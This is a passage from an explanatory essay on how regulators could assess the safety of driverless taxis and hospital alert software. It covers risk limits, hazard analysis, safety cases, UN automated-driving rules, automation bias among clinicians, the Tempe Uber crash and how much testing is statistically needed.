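
This rule keeps up the pressure to reduce risk but sets no upper limit on it, so a system could remain very dangerous if every remedy is expensive. Britain's safety regulator therefore adds limits. As a guideline, it treats an imposed risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the duty to reduce risk applies in full.

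Medicine weighs harm against benefit, because many useful treatments are dangerous. EU device law requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, software used on hospital wards saves 12 by prompting earlier treatment, while four others die because nurses relied on it and checked them less often. The software saves eight lives on balance, so it could pass despite the four deaths. The provider should still have to look for ways to prevent them.

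This criterion works best when the people at risk also benefit. Any patient on the ward, for example, could be saved by an alert. But a pedestrian gets no benefit from a stranger's taxi ride, so an authority should not let the passenger's convenience offset the pedestrian's risk.

### One fleet under three criteria

The United States had an estimated 36,640 road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but the full-year rate is a better basis because the rate varies by season.

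A fleet that drives a billion miles at the 2025 rate would have

$$\frac{1.10}{10^8} \times 10^9 = 11 \text{ expected deaths}$$

The other two criteria need further assumptions. There is no agreed death rate for competent and careful drivers, so the table uses half the average rate. For aviation's target, it uses one death per fatal accident and an average speed of 30 miles per hour, at which a billion miles takes about 33 million hours.

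| Criterion | Limit | Expected deaths in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the average driver | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 11 |
| Competent and careful driver | Half the average rate | 5.5 |
| Aviation's target for all system failures | $10^{-7}$ per hour | 3.3 |

The number of deaths allowed in the middle row depends on the reference driver. The criterion allows 7.7 deaths if careful drivers are 30% safer than average and 2.75 if they are 75% safer. A manufacturer that can choose its own reference driver can therefore change the permitted number of deaths almost threefold.

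Aviation's target for the whole aircraft is only about three times as strict as average human driving. Mistakenly applying the one-in-a-billion figure to the whole car would set the limit at 0.03 deaths, 330 times as strict as average human driving.

An authority would also need to calculate a taxi fleet's death rate and the benchmark on the same basis. The national rate includes deaths on fast rural roads, so a city fleet needs a benchmark from similar streets. The national rate also divides deaths by the mileage of all vehicles, including both cars in a collision. If the authority divides every death in the taxis' collisions by the taxis' mileage alone, the fleet will look more dangerous than it is.

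### When the average improves and one group loses

Suppose the fleet protects its passengers well but is worse than human drivers at detecting people on foot:

| Deaths per billion miles | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 9 | 4 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |

The fleet has 27% fewer deaths overall, so it meets the average-driver criterion, but it kills twice as many pedestrians. Outcomes also differ between groups in ordinary traffic. NHTSA estimates that US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025 while cyclist deaths rose by 4%. Some of that rise may reflect more cycling, so an authority should compare risk for the same amount of exposure where it can.

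The argument for approving the fleet is that it saves three lives, and that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. But children and people who cannot afford a taxi walk more than others, and they would bear a new risk they cannot refuse so that passengers could be safer. The fleet should therefore fail the assessment, at least in places where many people walk. The company could still run it on roads with few pedestrians while its engineers improve detection.

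The corresponding rule adds a condition for every group $g$:

$$r_{g,\text{new}} \le r_{g,\text{present}}$$

The authority should choose a few groups in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. With dozens of groups, some would appear worse off by chance alone.

The British consultation argues that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. However, its draft principle says only that cars should avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, which could allow some increase. The final text should define "disproportionate" or drop the word.

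### Fixing the number before the test

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, and the range of inputs over which the system must keep working, $\varepsilon$, before any testing begins. The range could specify, for example, how much glare or camera noise the system must tolerate. The developer would then use statistical sampling to show that the system meets the limit. If the authority publishes both in advance, the developer cannot adjust them after seeing its results, and the people at risk can challenge the choice.

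Their example is automatic emergency braking, with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour. They treat the limit as a budget to divide among failure modes:

$$\sum_i \omega_i \times P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

Here $\omega_i$ is how often the car meets condition $i$, and $P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i)$ is the probability that the system fails in that condition. Levy and Perl describe the exposures only roughly, so the numbers below are invented to show the method.

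| Condition | Exposure | Permitted failure probability | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 100% | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Glare | 5% | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Total | | | $10^{-9}$ |

The system is allowed to fail more often in rare conditions, because they contribute less to the total. With this budget, engineers have a separate target for each hazard and can see where improvement matters most. But the budget covers only the three listed conditions, all of which are disturbances to the image. It leaves out other difficult cases, such as a pedestrian in an unusual posture in perfect light. It also leaves out braking for no reason, which can cause a collision from behind, and combinations of conditions, such as glare on a scratched lens.

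The example also mixes units. The limit is per hour, but the test estimates the probability of a wrong answer per image, and Levy and Perl compare the two directly. A camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. One wrong image in a billion would then mean one every 28,000 hours or so, far more than one every billion hours. On the other hand, a single wrong image may be harmless if the next one is right. The useful quantity is

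$$\text{failures per hour} = \text{emergencies per hour} \times P(\text{missing the whole emergency})$$

If a car meets one emergency every 1,000 hours, a limit of $10^{-9}$ missed emergencies per hour allows the system to miss at most one emergency in a million. Engineers cannot calculate the probability of missing an emergency by multiplying the error rates for separate images, because a network that misses someone in a pale coat in one image will probably miss them in the next.

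The aviation figure is unrealistic for emergency braking. Aircraft designers reach it by combining independent components, so that several must fail at once, and DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. Emergency braking is also a backup for a human driver. A system that misses one emergency in ten would exceed the limit by a factor of 100,000, but it could still prevent most of the collisions that a driver alone would have, so refusing to approve it would probably lead to more deaths.

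It would be better to adopt aviation's method of dividing a total risk limit among hazards than to copy its numerical limit. At 30 miles per hour, the average US road death rate is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. An authority that wanted driverless taxis to be about three times as safe could set a total limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. If engineers identified 20 hazards that could each kill someone, the average limit for each would be $5 \times 10^{-9}$, or one death per 200 million hours.

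Levy and Perl think the authority should set the limit after public deliberation, and standards bodies should turn it into technical requirements. They don't specify what form the deliberation should take. They cite aviation as a precedent, but according to Vincent, aviation's limit came from accident statistics and engineering assumptions, without public debate. Levy and Perl also point out that some AI systems, such as those for emergency triage, have no accident record from which to derive a limit.

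The British government commissioned six public workshops on the "careful and competent" criterion, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. Participants gave it moderate support, and more once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. They found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and tended to talk about good driving rather than statistics. Few people could say whether a risk of $10^{-7}$ per hour is acceptable. An authority would learn more by asking them to choose between options stated as deaths per year, with pedestrians and passengers listed separately. An elected minister or legislature should then make the decision and publish the reasons.

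### Whether a published number licenses deaths

Many people find it offensive for a government to announce that a company may release a product that will kill 5.5 people per billion miles. FDA officials raised much the same objection to Peltzman's cost estimates.

Whoever decides whether to release a fleet of self-driving cars accepts some number of deaths, whether or not anyone writes the number down. If an authority approves the fleet after reviewing its safety case, it accepts whatever death rate the fleet turns out to have, and if it refuses, it accepts the 11 deaths per billion miles that human drivers cause. If the number is not stated openly, the provider's engineers may set it themselves when they choose how cautiously the cars drive, and pedestrians who never hear about that choice cannot object to it.

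The objection is stronger as a warning about incentives. A company that has met the published limit may stop reducing risk, or use the certificate as a defence in court. Levy and Perl themselves suggest that a certified failure rate might become a legal benchmark. The authority can reduce both dangers by treating the number as an upper limit, requiring further precautions wherever they are reasonably practicable, and leaving the company liable for the harm it causes.

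People can also read more certainty into a number than the evidence supports, which is partly why the British government did not set one. However, an authority can publish a limit even if it cannot verify before release that a system meets it. British law already requires the government to report each year on how safely the driverless fleet performs. Ministers could publish a limit now, approve cars on the best evidence available, and use those reports to check whether the fleet meets it.

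## Checking hazards, operating conditions and human supervision

A self-driving taxi company can get excellent test results by leaving out the situations in which its cars could kill people. An assessor should therefore read the provider's safety file before looking at any scores. The file should show that the provider knows how the system can cause harm and in which conditions it will work. It should describe what happens when those conditions no longer hold, and show whether the people who are supposed to step in can do so.

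### How the provider made its list of hazards

As the FAA warns, the usual method of asking how each part could fail works poorly for learned components. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the system's actions instead. For each action, the team considers four possibilities:

| Possibility | Taxi's brakes | Ward alert |
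|---|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | A patient with a spreading infection triggers no alert |
| It happens when it should not | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a van hits it from behind | A false alert draws the nurse away from a sicker patient |
| It happens at the wrong time | The car brakes a second too late | The alert sounds after the patient has collapsed |
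| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car moves off while someone is still crossing | The alert clears itself before anyone reads it |

The team can fill in this table without knowing how the network works inside, but the answers depend on who takes part. For example, a team without a nurse may never think of an alert that sounds while the only nurse on duty is resuscitating another patient.

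Published lists help to catch omissions. UL 4600 has long lists of topics and known pitfalls, and a safety case must address each one or explain its omission. The draft of UN Regulation No. 185 had an annex on the behaviour of other road users. It described animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A taxi company that checked its own list against the annex would notice if it had left out animals such as dogs or deer.

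An assessor can also estimate how many hazards are missing. Suppose the company lists $n_1 = 40$ hazards for picking up and dropping off passengers. A separate team analyses the same task without seeing the list and finds $n_2 = 20$, of which $m = 16$ are also on the company's list. If the teams searched independently, the total is about

$$\frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 20}{16} = 50$$

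The two teams found 44 hazards between them, leaving about six undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

### Harm when nothing is broken

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without a breakdown, covers incomplete requirements and the system's technical limits. Either is a "functional insufficiency", and the circumstance in which it produces dangerous behaviour is a "triggering condition". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a car failing to detect an object because of bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

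The standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes, which *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes. The examples here are invented:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An adult uses a marked crossing at noon | An unusual road marking that the car happens to handle well |
| Hazardous | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | A polished tanker reflects the road, and the car misses a cyclist beside it |

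The aim is to shrink both hazardous classes. For known hazards, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) sets out a sequence that leads from the operating conditions to a test. For low sun, it could go like this:

1. The operating conditions include driving west in the evening.
2. Engineers identify low sun as a triggering condition, because it washes out the camera image.
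3. They write a scenario in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb with the sun behind.
4. They make it concrete: the sun is five degrees above the horizon, the pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres a second and the car is travelling at 40 km/h.
5. They set a pass criterion, such as stopping at least a metre short.

If the car fails a test in low sun, the company can add a sensor that does not depend on daylight, make the car slow down in those conditions, or keep it off the road when the sun is low. The assessor should check that every known hazard in the file leads to a test or a restriction, and that someone has repeated the test after each fix.

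Engineers cannot write tests for scenarios they have not thought of. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 therefore relies on statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. How much testing this takes is a separate problem, but the file can show whether trials are still revealing new triggering conditions. If a road trial revealed 30 in its first 100,000 kilometres, 12 in the next 100,000 and four in the next, the engineers are probably running out of hazards to find on those streets. If the count stays at 30, the car is not ready. The assessor should also check the routes, since the count will fall if the trial cars keep driving round the same few blocks.

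### Operating conditions and what happens at their edge

An assessor learns very little from a company's statement that its taxis operate "in good weather". "Rain below 4 millimetres an hour" is more useful, provided the car can measure rain. A statement of operating conditions should cover at least the roads, speeds, light, weather and traffic, and explain how they depend on each other. For example, a car might be safe at 50 km/h on a dry road but only at 30 km/h on a wet one. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, asked the UN's drafters to mention such dependencies in their guidance, according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

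If operating conditions are described by six attributes with four values each, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. But there are only $15 \times 16 = 240$ pairs of values from different attributes, and a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover them all because each scenario covers 15 pairs. Covering every pair is a reasonable minimum, but it can still miss a hazard that needs three conditions together, such as a pale coat, dusk and a wet lens. The assessor should therefore ask for tests of such combinations wherever the hazard list suggests them.

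The most revealing tests are at the limits of a system's operating conditions. If rain gets heavier during a journey, an automated car has to detect the change, determine whether it can continue and respond before it can no longer detect the road. A European Commission proposal for the UN guidance would let authorities run their own tests inside, at the boundary of and outside the operating conditions. Hospital software needs the same check. If the provider built it for adults and a ward admits a 14-year-old, the software should refuse to give a score instead of presenting one as reliable.

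The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, argues that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define operating conditions precisely, because a loose definition means more testing. That is true before approval, but a company can also reduce testing by excluding conditions that its cars will meet anyway. In a city with 150 rainy days a year, a taxi approved only for dry weather will frequently reach the limits of its approved conditions, and the file should record how often this is expected to happen.

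### Data that match the conditions

Engineers write down their assumptions about where conventional software will work. Ullrich and colleagues point out that with a learned system, these assumptions are implicit in the data, and the test data reflect where the provider thinks the system may operate.

The simplest way to check the assumptions is to count how many test records come from each group of patients. Suppose the provider of the ward software tested it on 50,000 patient records, 2,000 of them from people over 85. That is 4% of the test, but on a geriatric ward half the patients may be that old. The assessor should also ask who decided which patients in the records had deteriorated, and whether doctors would agree. Records from the same patient also often appear in both the training data and the test data, which makes the software look better than it is.

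While running, some systems compare incoming data with the training data and warn when the two differ too much. The provider should show how often this detector misses an unfamiliar input. Ullrich and colleagues add that it is still unclear how particular defects in data, such as bias or a shift over time, affect safety. Well-matched data are therefore necessary but don't prove that the system is safe.

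### Misuse and attack

People will use the system in ways its designers did not intend. Passengers will open a driverless taxi's door in traffic, and teenagers will step in front of the taxi because they know it will stop. Nurses may silence an alert that has been wrong all night, and managers may use the risk score to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. Providers should design against foreseeable misuse where possible rather than rely on the manual, because few people read it.

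An attacker can also cause harm. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, note that a small disturbance to a visual sensor can make a driverless car misread a stop sign. The file should therefore list the ways into the system, including the link to the control centre, and give the results of attacks by outside testers. The hazard list should include each successful attack and what it could make the car do.

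### A safe fallback

When the taxi cannot continue, it has to reach what the UN rules call a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop in a safe place. A British paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the possible reasons: a collision, a fault, a remote shutdown, the end of the operating conditions or a failed handover to a human driver. Stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing can be dangerous. China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a car to be able to change lanes while bringing itself to safety if its human driver fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

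Many driverless taxis also depend on remote staff. Another British paper for the UN group distinguishes between staff who shut the car down, those who watch the fleet, those who advise the car and those who drive it remotely. It raises the possibility of new requirements for what the car does when the expected help does not come. An assessor can test how cars respond without that help by cutting the connection to 20 of them at once, as a network failure would.

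The ward software's fallback is easy to get wrong. If the link to the laboratory fails, the software stops raising alerts, and its screen looks the same as it would if every patient were stable. The software must display the failure prominently, and the hospital needs enough staff to go back to manual checks.

### A safety case for the driverless taxi

A safety case joins all this evidence to a claim. The provider states what it wants the assessor to believe, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A small one for the taxi could have this top claim:

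*Version 4.2 of the taxi, driving in the city centre by day or night at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or light rain, stays within the authority's risk limits for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.*

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. In those conditions, the car detects other road users and avoids hitting them | Tests for every known triggering condition; results on 12,000 images of pedestrians; 400,000 km on the road with safety drivers |
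| B. When the conditions end or a part fails, the car notices and reaches a safe place | Track tests with disabled sensors and artificial rain; simulated loss of connection |
| C. The company finds and corrects problems before they undermine A or B | Audit of fault reports; training records; timed drills for remote staff |

The assessor's job is to look for flaws in the company's safety case. The easiest first check is whether the evidence concerns the system that will be deployed. The company's records show that its 400,000 kilometres of trials used version 4.0, and that it has since retrained the network on more night images. The retraining probably improved the car, but it also changed the weights, so the company has to show that the old results still apply or repeat part of the trial.

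Next, the assessor breaks the results down by operating condition. The car missed 48 of the 12,000 pedestrians overall, or 0.4%, but it missed three in the 60 images that show rain at night, or 5%. With so few images the true rate is uncertain, but the stated conditions include rain at night, and the evidence for A is weakest there.

B's design is flawed because the car estimates rain from its camera images, which heavy rain blurs. The car may therefore be unable to recognise the limit of its operating conditions when it reaches it. Where one part of a system protects against the failure of another, the assessor should check whether the same cause could make both fail.

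The top claim could also be false even if A, B and C are all true, because none of these sub-claims covers passengers getting out of the taxi. A passenger could open a door into the path of a cyclist even though the car had detected the cyclist, hit nobody and suffered no fault, and the company had followed its procedures.

Finally, the assessor asks for the raw trial logs and finds nine episodes of sudden braking that staff had filed under passenger comfort. Providers write safety cases to persuade, so they tend to leave out evidence that does not fit. The best-known warning comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.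 An assessor should require the provider to include a section setting out the evidence against its own claims.

None of these problems requires the assessor to reject the taxi outright. The authority could approve it for dry weather while the company collects night-time rain data and fits a separate rain sensor. The authority should not approve passenger service until the company has resolved the problem with the doors.

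### What the UN rules require

The UN's June 2026 rules on automated driving use this kind of argument as the main evidence. Regulation No. 185 is the binding version, for countries with type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content but no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start putting all or part of the Global Technical Regulation into national law, or to give written notice if it decides it cannot. The United States is so far preparing only voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The EU already has its own binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

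The Alliance for Automotive Innovation went through the January 2026 draft of the global regulation paragraph by paragraph. The main duties were these:

| The manufacturer must | Section | The authority's check | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a safety management system | 5.1 | Audit the system | 6.1 |
| Test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the tests are credible | 5.2 | Assess the test environments | 6.2 |
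| Submit a safety case | 5.3 | Review it, and run its own tests if it chooses | 6.3 |

Regulation 185 has the same structure, but its section numbers are two higher. Both regulations also require the manufacturer to report dangerous events after release. According to UN News, each car must carry a data recorder.

The audit examines how the company manages risk, what it demands of its suppliers, and whether anyone acts on fault reports. It is evidence for sub-claim C in the taxi's safety case. The credibility check exists because errors in a simulator can make the car seem safer than it is. If the simulated rain falls in front of the camera but never wets the lens, a car that fails in real rain will pass in simulation. The obvious check is to run the same scenario on a track and compare the results. The draft also included questions about the qualifications of the people who built the simulator.

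The draft required the safety case to describe the system, explain its safety design, and present an argument made of claims and evidence. It also called for an independent review without specifying whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

### Why there are so few pass marks

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". One good reason for this is that the same regulation applies to cars, buses and lorries, and a braking test that suits a motorway lorry would reveal little about a city taxi. Another is that engineers can tune a car to pass any fixed test they know in advance. The knowledge needed to set pass marks is also missing. The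 Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist".

Nobody can verify before release that a car meets the rule against causing collisions. SAE International proposed guidance to help assessors apply this rule. Under the proposal, if a car helps to cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause and show, before approval, that it has dealt with it.

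Critics with opposite interests agree that the rules leave too much to judgement. The Alliance complains that manufacturers must cover all "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough, and says this leaves them with an infinite number of tests to run. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants objective criteria for comparing the car with a careful driver. It warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

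Governments have found gaps too. In September 2026 Britain reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. In October Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a system crashed, so its manufacturer could struggle to provide the analysis that SAE's guidance would require.

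The Alliance's remedy is weak. It wants clear, measurable requirements, but it says that nobody can yet measure the careful-driver benchmark and would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is at least as vague. It also objects to detailed rules about simulators and management, which are among the few parts that an assessor can check without much discretion.

It would be better to keep the safety case and add a short public list of scenarios, such as a child running out between parked vehicles, that every car must handle if they fall within its operating conditions. The assessor would vary the details and add scenarios that the manufacturer has not seen. Failing any scenario would be a clear reason to refuse approval, although passing them all would not prove that a car is safe. China's experience may show how well this works, since its representative said that its national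 rules add more detailed provisions to the UN draft.

Guidance can also make judgements more consistent. The Commission proposed that authorities judge test coverage by considering the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone. The UN group submitted a full guidance document on 13 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and has set up workshops where authorities can compare interpretations. Consistency would improve even more if each authority published the reasons for its decisions.

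### Testing the human supervisor

Providers often deal with a hazard by writing that a person will step in, and the assessor should check this claim like any other. Having a person in charge of every decision is not enough. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote a US delegation's point that a weapons operator who approves each strike by reflexively pressing a button has control but uses little judgement. A nurse who dismisses 40 alerts a shift is in a similar position.

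A supervisor can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where $t_{\text{act}}$ includes the time the car or the treatment takes to respond. An assessor can measure each part:

| What the supervisor needs | Test |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Cause a failure without warning, late in a long shift, and time the response |
| Ability to understand | Pause the test and ask what the system is doing and what will happen next |
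| Power to intervene | Check that the controls work, and that staff can use them without asking permission |
| Independent judgement | Plant wrong outputs and count how many people follow them |

### What investigators found in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when nobody runs such tests. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

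| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The Uber car first detects Herzberg, who is pushing a bicycle across the road |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software classifies Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and changes its answer several times |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | The car starts to slow down and sounds an alert |
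| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her previous path, so it could not predict where she was going. The engineers had added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing hard braking.

At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in 0.2 seconds, so nobody could have used that alert to avoid the crash. The only safeguard left was the operator, who had to watch the road without prompting. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but the operator was looking at a phone until about a second before impact.

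The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did.

Under the January draft of the UN rules, a car that may hand control back to a person must keep checking that the person is "awake" and "correctly seated". The operator in Tempe met both conditions. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter test for handover. The person would have to be in a position to use the controls, look at the relevant areas around the car and show an appropriate response. The last condition is the most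 valuable because it tests what the person does. Manufacturers should also test handovers with ordinary drivers, and the Commission's proposed guidance states that testing should not be limited to engineers.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians supervise diagnostic software by comparing its advice with their own judgement. Several experiments have measured how well they do this when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

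| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But there were only five of these radiologists, and these figures don't show how any group would have done without suggestions.

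In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and compared their diagnoses with and without AI advice. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

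The loss from biased advice was about four times the gain from ordinary advice. If a provider sold the software to many similar hospitals and it was biased at a share $p$ of them, overall accuracy would fall when

$$11.3\,p > 2.9\,(1 - p)$$

which is when $p$ exceeds about 20%. Patients in the affected hospitals would be worse off whatever the average.

Training may not stop people from relying on wrong advice from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared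 with 84.9% for the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

All three experiments took place away from real patients. On a ward, a nurse can see that a patient looks grey and sweaty, and may overrule the software. But the nurse has less time than a volunteer in a study, and may have relied on the software for months.

The provider of the ward software should therefore run its own experiment. Nurses who have used the software for several weeks would work a simulated shift in which it does not flag some deteriorating patients, while a comparison group works the same shift without it. If the nurses with the software notice 70% of those patients and the others notice 85%, the software makes nurses miss an extra 15 in every 100 patients it fails to flag. The provider has to include these additional missed patients when it weighs the software's benefits against its risks.

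## How much testing is enough

A million miles without a death is very little evidence that a fleet of driverless taxis is safe. At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cause an average of 0.011 deaths over that distance. A fleet 100 times as dangerous would still have about a one-in-three chance of causing none. An assessor needs to know how long a clean record must be to rule out a dangerous system.

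### A run with no failures

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, where a trial can be a mile, an hour or a patient. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The assessor wants this chance to be small for any system that exceeds the limit. If $C$ is the required confidence, the condition is

$$(1-p)^n \le 1 - C$$

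Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$. At 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, so the test needs about $3/p$ trials. At 99% it needs about $4.6/p$.

The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. The probability that a system that passes is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

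The amount of testing the rule requires depends heavily on the limit, which the authority has to choose on other grounds. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The required distance increases as human drivers become safer. The full-year rate for 2025 gives 272 million miles, while the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), gives 294 million.

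For aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of testing. That is about 340,000 years of continuous running for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

Diagnostic software is much easier to test. To show that a tool detects at least 95% of patients with a disease, the assessor sets $p$ at 5% and tests the tool on 59 patients who have the disease. The tool must detect it in all of them. If 1% of patients have the disease, the provider has to collect about 5,900 records to find 59 cases. However, a tool that detects 98% of cases has only a 30% chance of passing this test. A test with 181 cases that allows up to four misses gives the same protection against a bad tool, and the 98% tool would pass it 70% of the time.

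All these figures assume independent trials, and test reports often count trials that are not. Take the 12,000 pedestrian images in the taxi company's safety case. If they show 600 people in 20 frames each, and the car's results on two frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.8, the images carry about as much information as

$$\frac{12{,}000}{1 + (20-1) \times 0.8} \approx 740$$

independent ones. The rule also assumes that the test conditions match those in use, that nobody changes the system during the test, and that someone notices every failure.

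### When something fails

Real systems fail during tests, so Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for a run with $k$ failures:

$$C = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

For rare failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly a fixed number divided by $n$. The last column applies this approximation to the 2025 death rate.

| Failures seen | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
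|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 272 million |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 431 million |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 572 million |
| 5 | $10.5/n$ | 956 million |

A single death adds about 160 million miles to the test. The company also has to set the rules in advance, because if it can extend the test after each death until the fleet passes, a fleet whose death rate is right at the limit will pass more than one time in 20. If the company repairs the software after a death, it has to start counting miles again from zero.

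Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed to show it at 95% confidence, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds. A car that is really 20% safer would need about 11 billion miles, and one that is 5% safer would need 215 billion. By the same formula, a car that is 10% safer, the lower threshold in RAND's comparison of early and late release, would need about 51 billion, and a car twice as safe as the average driver would need about 1.1 billion.

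### The limit for very reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability this high because the testing is impractical.

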